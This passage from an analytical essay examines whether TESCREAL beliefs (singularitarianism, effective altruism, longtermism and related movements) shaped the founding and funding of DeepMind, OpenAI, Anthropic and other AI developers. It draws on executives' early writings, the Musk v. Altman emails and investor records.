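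It is less clear that Musk wants posthumans to replace us. In 2014, before he co-founded OpenAI, he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Musk has repeated the comparison since. The 2014 tweet is evidence that he expected superintelligence, but not that he thought we should be replaced by it.

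Altman used the same image in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He guessed that people would either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it, which he called probably our best-case scenario. This is an openly transhumanist hope. But his idea of merging ranged from putting electrodes in the brain to becoming close friends with a chatbot. Many ChatGPT users have arguably formed such friendships already, without becoming posthuman.

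He has also backed transhumanist projects. According to Truthdig, he and 24 others signed up with Nectome, a start-up that wants to preserve customers' brains for later uploading to a computer, through a procedure that kills them. He also secretly put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to prolong life. He cannot have made a secret payment for publicity, but he did have business reasons to support both companies. Y Combinator, the investment firm he then ran, had backed Nectome, and a company that sold longer lives could make its owners very rich.

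In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He had no AI company to promote at the time, so the post is stronger evidence of what he believes than anything he has said about AGI since.

His views on longtermism and effective altruism are less clear. He has said that "galaxies are indeed at risk" if AGI goes wrong, which makes little sense unless the distant future matters a great deal. He has also questioned longtermism's "branding", but he may dislike the name and still accept the idea. In 2023 he called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement", according to *The Wall Street Journal*. By then Bankman-Fried's arrest had made it embarrassing to be associated with the movement.

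In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the take-off towards superintelligence had begun but that daily life would go on much as before. This is a much milder version of singularitarianism than Kurzweil's, because people would hardly notice the Singularity, though it may be easier to persuade customers and politicians to accept it.

### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Two of DeepMind's founders have said less about philosophy. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 2025 interview in which Hassabis said that AGI could solve "root-node problems", whose solution would lead to many others. His examples were terrible diseases, short lives and the need for new sources of energy. If these were all solved, he said, people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy".

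Hassabis therefore hoped for longer lives and a future in space, as transhumanists and cosmists do. He did not say that people should become something other than human, or that future settlers of the galaxy matter more than people who are sick today. He was also speaking to a journalist, as the head of a Google division, about Google's most ambitious product.

Legg gave more revealing answers in 2011, when DeepMind was a small, independent start-up. In an interview on LessWrong, the Rationalists' forum, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Most AI researchers then regarded such forecasts as eccentric, so a founder who made them could have lost credibility with future colleagues. Legg's answers suggest that he shared the singularitarian forecast, and they show that he discussed it with Rationalists. They don't show that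 he was a longtermist, since 2028 was only 17 years away.

Hassabis, Legg, Altman and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics signed it too. The four executives' signatures show that they were willing to describe AI as an existential risk in public, but someone could have signed the statement simply because they wanted to stay alive.

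### Dario Amodei

There is much more evidence about the early beliefs of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In November 2026 *The New York Times* published a profile based on interviews with more than two dozen of his classmates, friends, teachers and colleagues. Amodei declined to take part. Estadão's *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic* is a Portuguese translation of part of the profile.

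In 2007, when Amodei was a 24-year-old physics student at Princeton, he told a visiting school friend, Colin Heckman, about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had just read. He thought the Singularity could come in their lifetimes. Heckman remembers him as obsessed, and convinced that people would be finished unless they built AI the right way. Amodei was also reading *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before founding LessWrong. A Chinese account of the profile, 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), adds that he expected the Singularity before 2040 and imagined people merging with machines.

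These recollections are valuable because Amodei had no company to promote in 2007. But Heckman was describing a conversation 19 years later, after his friend had become famous for building AI, and people tend to remember the parts of a conversation that later turned out to matter. Yudkowsky told the *Times* that Amodei does not ask for or take his advice now, and that he could not recall Amodei ever doing so, so any influence probably came through Yudkowsky's writing.

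The profile describes rationalism and effective altruism as central to Amodei's outlook. Torres went further and discussed it under the heading "NYT: Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList". Whether he is one depends on which of Torres's definitions is used. He easily meets the loose one, since he has links to several of the movements. The strict one requires at least four of the seven. He meets it if he is a transhumanist, singularitarian, Rationalist and effective altruist, but he denies being an effective altruist. Under Torres's newer rule, he would have to believe that we ought to create a posthuman species. He imagined a merger with machines when he was 24, but that is not quite the same as believing we have a duty to bring it about.

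The best early record of Amodei's beliefs is a 2010 post he wrote for GiveWell, which evaluates charities, about how he had decided where to give $10,000. He had discovered GiveWell in 2008 through the economist Tyler Cowen's blog and become active in its online discussions. GiveWell estimated at the time that VillageReach, which improved vaccine deliveries in Africa, prevented an infant's death for about $545, and that Stop TB, which treated tuberculosis, prevented a death for between $150 and $750. Stop TB looked cheaper in theory, but Amodei chose VillageReach because Stop TB's money passed through so many governments, clinics and drug suppliers that he found it hard to see what a donation achieved.

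The post is strong evidence that Amodei thought like an effective altruist in 2010, when the movement barely had a name, but like the kind who buys bed nets. He gave up a possibly larger benefit for one he could check, whereas Bostrom argues that people should accept an unmeasurably small chance of an enormous benefit.

Amodei may also want powerful AI because of his father, who died in 2006 after years with hepatitis C. The drugs of the time cured only about 40 to 50 per cent of patients. A former girlfriend of Amodei's told the *Times* that a few more years of medical progress might have saved his father. Amodei moved from theoretical physics into biology, and later came to see AI as a way to speed up all of science. He had read Kurzweil, but a person can want to speed up science without having done so.

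### Amodei's essays and private remarks

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expected this to eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan. He also criticised people who talk about AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and said he wanted to avoid the "sci-fi baggage" of uploaded minds and space exploration.

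Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that Amodei was objecting only to how the ideas were presented, because his own predictions were just as radical. This is partly right. Elsewhere in the essay Amodei called mind uploading "almost certainly possible in principle" and left it out mainly because he thought it would take longer than the period he was discussing. He also looked forward to "biological freedom", in which people would control their own bodies and perhaps live as long as they wanted, a hope similar to More and Morrow's in 1988.

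But the benefits in the essay go mostly to people who are alive now or soon will be, such as cancer patients and the citizens of poor countries. He makes the case for AI without appealing to trillions of digital people, so the essay is good evidence of transhumanism but not of longtermism or cosmism.

Amodei's views also fit poorly with those of the Extropians, who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible and distrusted government. In 2025 he warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, opposed a ten-year ban on regulating AI, and called for controls on chip exports to China, as Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reported. In 2026 he urged slower development, which also seems at odds with Extropian views.

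Amodei still expects something like the Singularity. In his January 2026 essay, excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do and says it may be only one or two years until one generation of AI builds the next without human help. Singularitarians have predicted this kind of self-improvement for decades, but by 2026 a person could also come to expect it just from watching how AI companies work.

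Some of Amodei's remarks to colleagues suggest he means what he writes. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in *The Information*, describes a closed meeting with investors and advisers earlier that year. A board member proposed a publicity campaign about the good AI could do, such as discovering drugs. Amodei refused, saying companies used to do that sort of thing but this was a more existential matter. He also had Anthropic's economists model how the Singularity would affect growth and unemployment, and an employee said Amodei always had the Singularity on his mind.

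The refusal is good evidence of sincerity, since a cheerful campaign would probably have helped the company. But Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones, and urged viewers to ask hard questions about AI. By then the company was using its seriousness about danger to advertise itself, much as AI Now would expect. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that had received money from Anthropic, is quoted in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* calling Amodei "extremely principled" and not "cynical or expedient".

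Friends and colleagues told the *Times* that Amodei believed only he and like-minded technologists could be trusted to build something so dangerous. But he has said publicly that he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, being in charge of the technology's future, *Fortune* reported in February 2026. He may sincerely hold both views, wishing someone else were in charge but trusting none of the people available. The account from his friends and colleagues fits the charge of ideological capture better, because someone who trusts only a few like-minded people is unlikely to listen to outsiders.

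### Anthropic's leaders disown effective altruism

In March 2025 *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She said she was not an expert on it, didn't "identify with that terminology" and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has said publicly that he is not an effective altruist and agrees with only some of the ideas, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

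Effective altruists were among those who objected. A post on one of their forums accused Anthropic of not being candid and pointed out that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded GiveWell and joined Anthropic that January. Askell used to be married to MacAskill, and both she and Dario Amodei were among the first to sign an effective altruist organisation's pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income.

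The marriages show whom these people knew, but the pledge is better evidence of belief because it commits a person to giving up a lot of money for effective altruist reasons. The pledge and the GiveWell post make it hard to believe that Dario Amodei was never close to the movement. He could still have left it, or he could share most of its ideas but dislike the name, just as many people believe that women and men deserve equal treatment but would not call themselves feminists.

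Nobody else can refute Daniela Amodei's answer, which was about her own identity, but a survey of Anthropic's staff could test Askell's answer about the company. Neither answer would settle whether these leaders hold TESCREAL beliefs, since a person can believe in the Singularity or existential risk without being an effective altruist. But the denials are evidence that Anthropic has been less than candid. It had reasons to distance itself from effective altruism after FTX collapsed, and more reasons in 2026, when the Trump administration began attacking effective altruists.

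### Three studies of executives' writing

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is more systematic than quoting executives one at a time, which lets a critic choose the most damaging lines. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 powerful people in AI, found 32 texts by them, and selected 14, two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. These were Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, and the investors Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing suitable, so the study leaves out two of the most important people in this debate.

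Pérez-Urbina was looking for the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. The method was to label sentences that expressed the doctrine and sentences that went against it, then count them per thousand words, giving the more important kinds double weight. The score for adherence is

adherence = pro − anti,

so a text with 10 weighted points for the doctrine and 5 against it scores 5. A separate score for balance divides the smaller number by the sum of the two. The same text scores 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33, where 0 is completely one-sided and 0.5 is perfectly even.

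The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the scores varied widely. Andreessen's two texts were extreme, while *Machines of Loving Grace* counted as "Benign Techno-Optimism", which combines great hopes with doubts that technology is enough. Amodei's remarks at the 2023 AI Safety Summit scored strongly against the doctrine. Ten of the 14 texts both described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13 texts, the writer acknowledged risks and then justified them, played them down or proposed more technology. In the other, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen acknowledged no concerns.

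These scores depend heavily on the occasion. Amodei gave his 2023 remarks to explain Anthropic's safety rules, so he talked about rules. Altman moved from a moderate score to an extreme one between July and September 2024, and he is unlikely to have changed his philosophy in that time. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience rather than a change of belief. Also, a single author decided which sentences counted, and another reader might have labelled some differently.

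The study had no labels for posthumans, digital minds, settling space or the moral weight of future people, so it could not have found the TESCREAL bundle even if all seven writers believed in it. An executive who hoped that AI would cure malaria could score as highly as one who hoped to upload their mind to a computer. Pérez-Urbina found a broader faith in technology, which many people outside these movements share.

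Barkett compared only two essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, but read them more closely. Barkett found that both men denied they could prophesy the future but did so anyway, and that both presented AGI as the next stage of human progress. Altman, for example, placed the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, which makes it sound inevitable rather than like something investors paid for. Both men mentioned dangers but didn't let them affect their conclusions. They also made companies like theirs seem indispensable while saying almost nothing about their commercial interests.

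Barkett attributes these similarities mainly to the two companies' position. Their leaders need enormous sums of money and face little regulation, and they are drawn to stories that make their authority seem natural. This explanation competes with the TESCREAL one because it implies that someone with no interest in Kurzweil would write much the same essay after a few years in Altman's job. Two essays are too few to establish that, and Barkett acknowledges that no other company is in quite the same position to serve as a comparison. An essay by a scientist who shares Amodei's hopes but has no company would help test this.

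Belsunces Gonçalves's study is the only one of the three that claims to find longtermism. It examines statements by AGI's leading promoters and sorts the uncertainties around AGI into nine kinds, including what it is, when it will arrive, what it will be worth and who will govern it. The paper's main idea is "deep hype", or promises so large and distant that they are nearly impossible to check now. It concludes that this hype advances a programme that is both longtermist and "cyberlibertarian", meaning hostile to democratic control of technology and markets.

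The paper is theoretical, and Belsunces Gonçalves does not explain how the statements were chosen or count how many fit the conclusion. Some fit badly, such as Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths. Belsunces Gonçalves treats it as a longtermist obligation, but Andreessen was talking about people who die in car crashes, pandemics and wars, not people in the far future. Not all the promises are hard to check, either. Legg forecasts a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, so readers can soon see whether it has arrived.

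The two theories about marketing and position explain the executives' essays better than they explain what the executives said earlier. Amodei was a physics student in 2007, Legg ran a start-up with nothing to sell in 2011, and Altman had no AI company in February 2015. Each already expected machines to surpass people and thought this could be disastrous, so they could not have formed these views by running a frontier developer. Their early remarks are much better evidence of singularitarianism and a fear of extinction than of the other TESCREAL beliefs, because a person who expects superhuman AI within a lifetime can care how it turns out without considering 10⁵² future lives.

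## How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded and funded

Legg, Altman and Amodei expected superhuman machines before they had frontier AI companies to promote. For the origin claim to hold, such beliefs must also have led them to start their companies, or led other people to fund them, when founders and investors without the beliefs would have done something else.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

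Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had the closest ties to the movements. He had worked at a start-up run by Ben Goertzel, and his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. According to BTW Media's *Who is Demis Hassabis?*, he already knew both co-founders well. He had met Legg at a neuroscience unit at University College London, and Suleyman was a friend of his brother, so the three did not find each other through a transhumanist mailing list.

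Hassabis and Legg found DeepMind's first big investor through a singularitarian conference. In August 2010 they both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, an annual event that Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had helped to start. According to the journalist Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), they hoped to meet Thiel there, and met him at a party at his house. Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about the game instead of his company. Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) credits this conversation with winning DeepMind's first major investment.

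If DeepMind's founders went to the summit to raise money, their attendance reveals little about their beliefs. But their choice of where to look for money is significant, because in 2010 most investors would have dismissed a company that had no product and wanted to build AGI, whereas Thiel had been giving money to the Singularity Institute for years. Those donations could not make him richer, so they are good evidence that he took the subject seriously. His investment in DeepMind is weaker evidence, because a venture capitalist might have made it just for profit.

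In a February 2023 tweet, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI to stop, and Altman had no part in founding DeepMind. But he helped make the decision to start OpenAI, so his tweet is some of the most direct testimony for the origin claim.

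Torres relies more on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped found two organisations that study existential risk. In Truthdig, Torres cites Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind as an example of longtermists contributing to its founding. Tallinn has corrected a similar account, in a forum exchange titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He wrote that his fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. His investment could have helped DeepMind survive, but it came too late to have caused its founding. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million, so his share would have been worth roughly $6.5 million.

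LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations, also lists Musk, the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister and the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures among DeepMind's owners. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. Google has owned all of DeepMind since the sale, so these early investments no longer give anyone a stake in it.

### Why Altman and Musk started OpenAI

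Far more is public about OpenAI, because Musk sued it and the two sides released years of private messages. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He later planned bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

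These messages supply the belief that separates Altman from Yudkowsky, namely that somebody worse will build AGI if he doesn't.

Musk worried about Google even more than Altman did. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". Two months later, when a reporter told his office that Mark Zuckerberg had called his fears about AI "hysterical", Musk replied that no single company or person should control such a powerful technology, and that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI for this reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports pre-trial evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies run by Google's founders and Zuckerberg.

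According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that he had asked Larry Page, one of Google's founders, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page answered that this would be fine so long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Fortune (2026) noted how much of the company's history he was attributing to a single word. Musk was a plaintiff describing a private conversation from more than a decade earlier, and the story makes him look good. The 2016 emails are evidence that he feared Google, but they don't confirm the details of the quarrel.

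If the story is true, it both supports and weakens the TESCREAL critique. Two billionaires apparently fell out over whether machines should succeed humanity, a question few people outside these movements were asking. Torres counts both men as followers of the bundle and describes Page's version of it as "digital utopianism". But Torres's newer test is whether someone wants a posthuman species, and by that test Page was the TESCREAList in the argument, and Musk helped start OpenAI to stop him.

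The founders also knew the Rationalists' arguments. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk a post from the Rationalist blog Slate Star Codex warning that giving powerful AI to everyone could be dangerous, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within the hour and was already familiar with the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself very suddenly. He accepted that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to its goal, but thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

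In the compiled emails, some of them redacted, the founders wrote about Google, dictatorship and the possibility that everyone would die. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The emails are strong evidence that fear of existential risk, in the ordinary sense, contributed to OpenAI's founding. They contain nothing about uploaded minds, settling the galaxy or the number of people who might live there, so they are poor evidence that cosmism or Bostrom's arithmetic contributed too.

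### Money and control

Some of OpenAI's founders gave up a good deal of money. The company paid its founding team $275,000 a year plus a small share in the start-ups backed by Y Combinator. Brockman recorded that Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Brockman also believed that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by leaving Google. These sacrifices count against the view that the founders only wanted to get rich, though a scientist might have accepted less money for the freedom to publish or the chance to work with Sutskever.

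In 2017 Sutskever estimated that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, while Google's main AI research group had about 100,000. He thought that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. That year the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of it. In September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they feared an "AGI dictatorship" under either him or Hassabis. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return "drive our decisions". In the same message they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

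That letter is unusually good evidence because its writers were criticising themselves in private and risked losing both partners. It shows that they sincerely feared what AGI might do and were also tempted by money and control. Brockman later mixed principle and advantage in much the same way when he called "the moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool", since a company can sincerely hold a belief and also use it to hire people at below-market pay.

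OpenAI (2024) says that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, and that he left after the others refused to give him control. Musk argued in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he paid for. No court settled which account is right. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

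### The billion-dollar pledge and the Open Philanthropy grant

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise of $1 billion from its backers. Altman and Brockman had planned to announce $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

Altman had approached rich people with very different views. TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) describes an October 2015 exchange in which Altman hoped for a donation from Bill Gates but doubted that Zuckerberg would give, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Altman had suggested a governing group made up of himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had become a leading funder of effective altruism. This group looks more like rich technologists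 interested in philanthropy than longtermists.

The backers paid much less than they had promised. OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million and the other donors gave more than $90 million in total, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Together that is about $135 million, or 13.5 per cent of the pledge. OPB puts Musk's contribution at $38 million.

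In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which gives away most of Moskovitz's money, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy received no equity, but in return for the grant its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and took joint responsibility for overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy proposed this larger partnership in response.

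Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant fit the origin claim well. It called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us" and said it was willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large impact. It was particularly interested in the possibility that AI would transform the world within 20 years, in which case it expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important. Unlike Bostrom's calculation, this argument doesn't depend on people in the far future, because most people alive in 2017 could expect to see the result.

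The same page discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These personal ties may explain why the two organisations trusted each other, or why they were discussing a grant at all, but they can't explain its size. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI benefited less from the money than from the endorsement of people known for worrying about AI.

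The grant came 15 months after OpenAI's launch, so at most it gave a small laboratory more time before it had to find investors. Karnofsky did not push OpenAI to become a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, reported in September 2017 that the plan to do so had "irked" Karnofsky, and that he might give more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 anyway, and the venture capitalists Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla led the first investment.

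### Anthropic

Effective altruism played a bigger part in the founding of Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, and at least nine colleagues joined them, according to an article that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them safe would take something more than scale.

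The first of these beliefs came from experiments at OpenAI, where Amodei had helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. People who shared no philosophy could look at the same results and draw the same conclusion, so independent agreement explains part of Anthropic's founding. The second belief has more to do with the movements, although an engineer who hasn't read Bostrom can also want a product to be safe. Researchers who had just produced GPT-3 also had ordinary reasons to want their own company.

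Anthropic's investors are stronger evidence for the origin claim than its founders' stated reasons. Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, also invested. Other investors included James McClave and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Amodei said at the time that the company would focus on research for the immediate future, so these investors could not expect revenue soon.

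Anthropic's second round, in 2022, raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried as lead investor, and his exchange, FTX, supplied about $500 million. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the resulting stake in 2024. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested again in the 2022 round.

All of these people could have expected both to make money and to influence AI, and their investments don't show which mattered more. But so many funders of existential risk research are unlikely to have picked the same young company by chance. They may have backed it because they shared the founders' beliefs or because they knew the founders personally. The 2017 grant page shows that Karnofsky, who directed much of Moskovitz's giving, had shared a house with one founder and was about to marry another. Either reason would lead to the same investments here, so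 the list of investors doesn't distinguish between them.

Large companies soon replaced the movement's donors as Anthropic's funders. Google invested in 2023, and Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 in a base offering of about $81 billion.

### How much of the money came from believers

The table compares early funding from people tied to the movements with later funding. An investor counts as tied if they had funded or led organisations in these movements, or had publicly endorsed their ideas, whether or not they held every belief in the bundle.

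| Company | Early money | Part from investors tied to the movements | Later money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Several private rounds before the 2014 sale | Thiel made the first major investment; Tallinn ended with about 1% of the company | Google owns all of it |
| OpenAI | About $135 million in donations | About 22% from Open Philanthropy; at most 56% if Musk counts too | $122 billion in one round in March 2026 |
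| Anthropic | $704 million in two rounds | At least 71% | $8 billion from Amazon by 2024; $81 billion share offering in 2026 |

The figure for OpenAI depends on whether Musk is counted. Open Philanthropy's grant was 22 per cent of the donations (30 ÷ 135), and adding $45 million for Musk raises the share to 56 per cent (75 ÷ 135). The 56 per cent is an upper limit, because Musk gave less than $45 million and the other donors gave more than $90 million. Musk had not yet endorsed MacAskill's book when he gave the money, but he had already recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Counting Thiel, who joined in the original pledge, would add whatever he actually paid.

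The 71 per cent figure for Anthropic is FTX's $500 million divided by $704 million. The true share is higher, because Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested.

By 2026 these sums were tiny compared with the companies' funding. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI's March round, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Those three supplied 90 per cent of the round. All the donations to the original non-profit equal about 0.1 per cent of that round, and Anthropic's first two rounds less than 1 per cent of its share offering.

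But a small amount of early money can matter more than a large amount later. If DeepMind had run out of money in 2012, Google could not have bought it in 2014. How much the early money mattered depends on what DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could have raised elsewhere at the time. DeepMind probably had the fewest alternatives, since hardly anyone was funding AGI in 2010. OpenAI had wealthy founders and, by 2018, what Brockman called a "very large appetite" among investors. Anthropic's founders had just built the most impressive language model in the world and would probably have found money somewhere, though perhaps on terms that left less time for research.

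### Companies with other origins

Torres has said that every major company in the AI race "directly emerged" from the TESCREAL movement, but told Midlane that Meta might be an exception. A look at five other developers of very capable AI shows that Meta is not the only exception.

xAI is the best additional example for Torres's argument. Musk founded it in 2023 and has since merged it with SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Any roots it has in the TESCREAL movements come through Musk, and it also has roots in his long quarrel with OpenAI.

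Meta's founding had no connection to the TESCREAL movements. Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has ridiculed fears of human extinction. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that machines would always be subservient "unless we really mess something up", and thought that disease and violence were much more likely to cause disaster. He eventually adopted the goal of superintelligence, and in 2025 he set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers from OpenAI to staff it. By then OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so he had a commercial reason to pursue the goal that did not depend on Kurzweil's ideas.

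Microsoft is older than all seven movements in their modern form. Its first proposal to OpenAI, a draft agreement from September 2016, offered $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. In exchange, OpenAI would evaluate Microsoft's software and "evangelize" it to other developers. The draft listed Microsoft's goals as improving its cloud service for AI, attracting new developers and getting joint publicity. Musk said it made him "nauseous", and Altman got the promotional terms removed. Nothing in the draft suggests that Microsoft cared about superintelligence. Microsoft now develops its own models under Suleyman, so some of DeepMind's influence has reached it through hiring, but long after it had become a technology giant.

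The Chinese developers are the hardest for Torres to explain. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which had been using machine learning to trade shares. In interviews he has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and that his motives are curiosity and a wish for Chinese companies to invent things instead of copying them. Yang Zhilin, who had studied language models at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in the same year, and Alibaba became one of its main investors. Neither company has known ties to effective altruism, the Rationalists or organised transhumanism.

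DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore have roots in the movements, to different degrees, while Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot do not. Torres's statement is false for four of the eight companies, and "directly" is too strong for DeepMind, whose chief founder had wanted to build AI since he was young.

Torres could defend a weaker claim, that companies with roots in the movements started the race and the rest joined in. The dates partly support this, since DeepSeek and Moonshot both appeared within months of ChatGPT's success. But High-Flyer had bought thousands of advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out, and a company can copy a profitable rival without sharing its beliefs. Companies that do so are also evidence against the idea that only an ideology could make anyone want AGI.

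### Would the race have happened without them?

Much of the technology came from people with no connection to the bundle. In 2012 a university group in Toronto that included Sutskever showed how well large neural networks could recognise images. In 2017 researchers at Google, working mainly on translation, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google had far more computing power than its rivals. Andrej Karpathy, who then worked for Musk at Tesla, reported in January 2018 that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. With that much talent and money, Google would almost certainly have built powerful language models eventually.

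By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it kept from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google then hurried out a competitor. Without OpenAI, the public race would probably have started at least a year or two later, since OpenAI had also done the most to show that making language models bigger would keep improving them. This is a guess, because a scientist at Google or Facebook might have bet on larger models in 2019, and a Chinese company might have released the first popular chatbot.

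The founders more clearly affected the number of companies. Musk feared DeepMind, so he and Altman started OpenAI. The Amodeis and their colleagues were dissatisfied with OpenAI, so they started Anthropic. Musk fell out with OpenAI and then started xAI. Each time, people who considered AI dangerous added another competitor, usually because they trusted themselves more than the people already developing it. People who thought of AI as ordinary software would have had less reason to do this and might have stayed at Google for the better pay.

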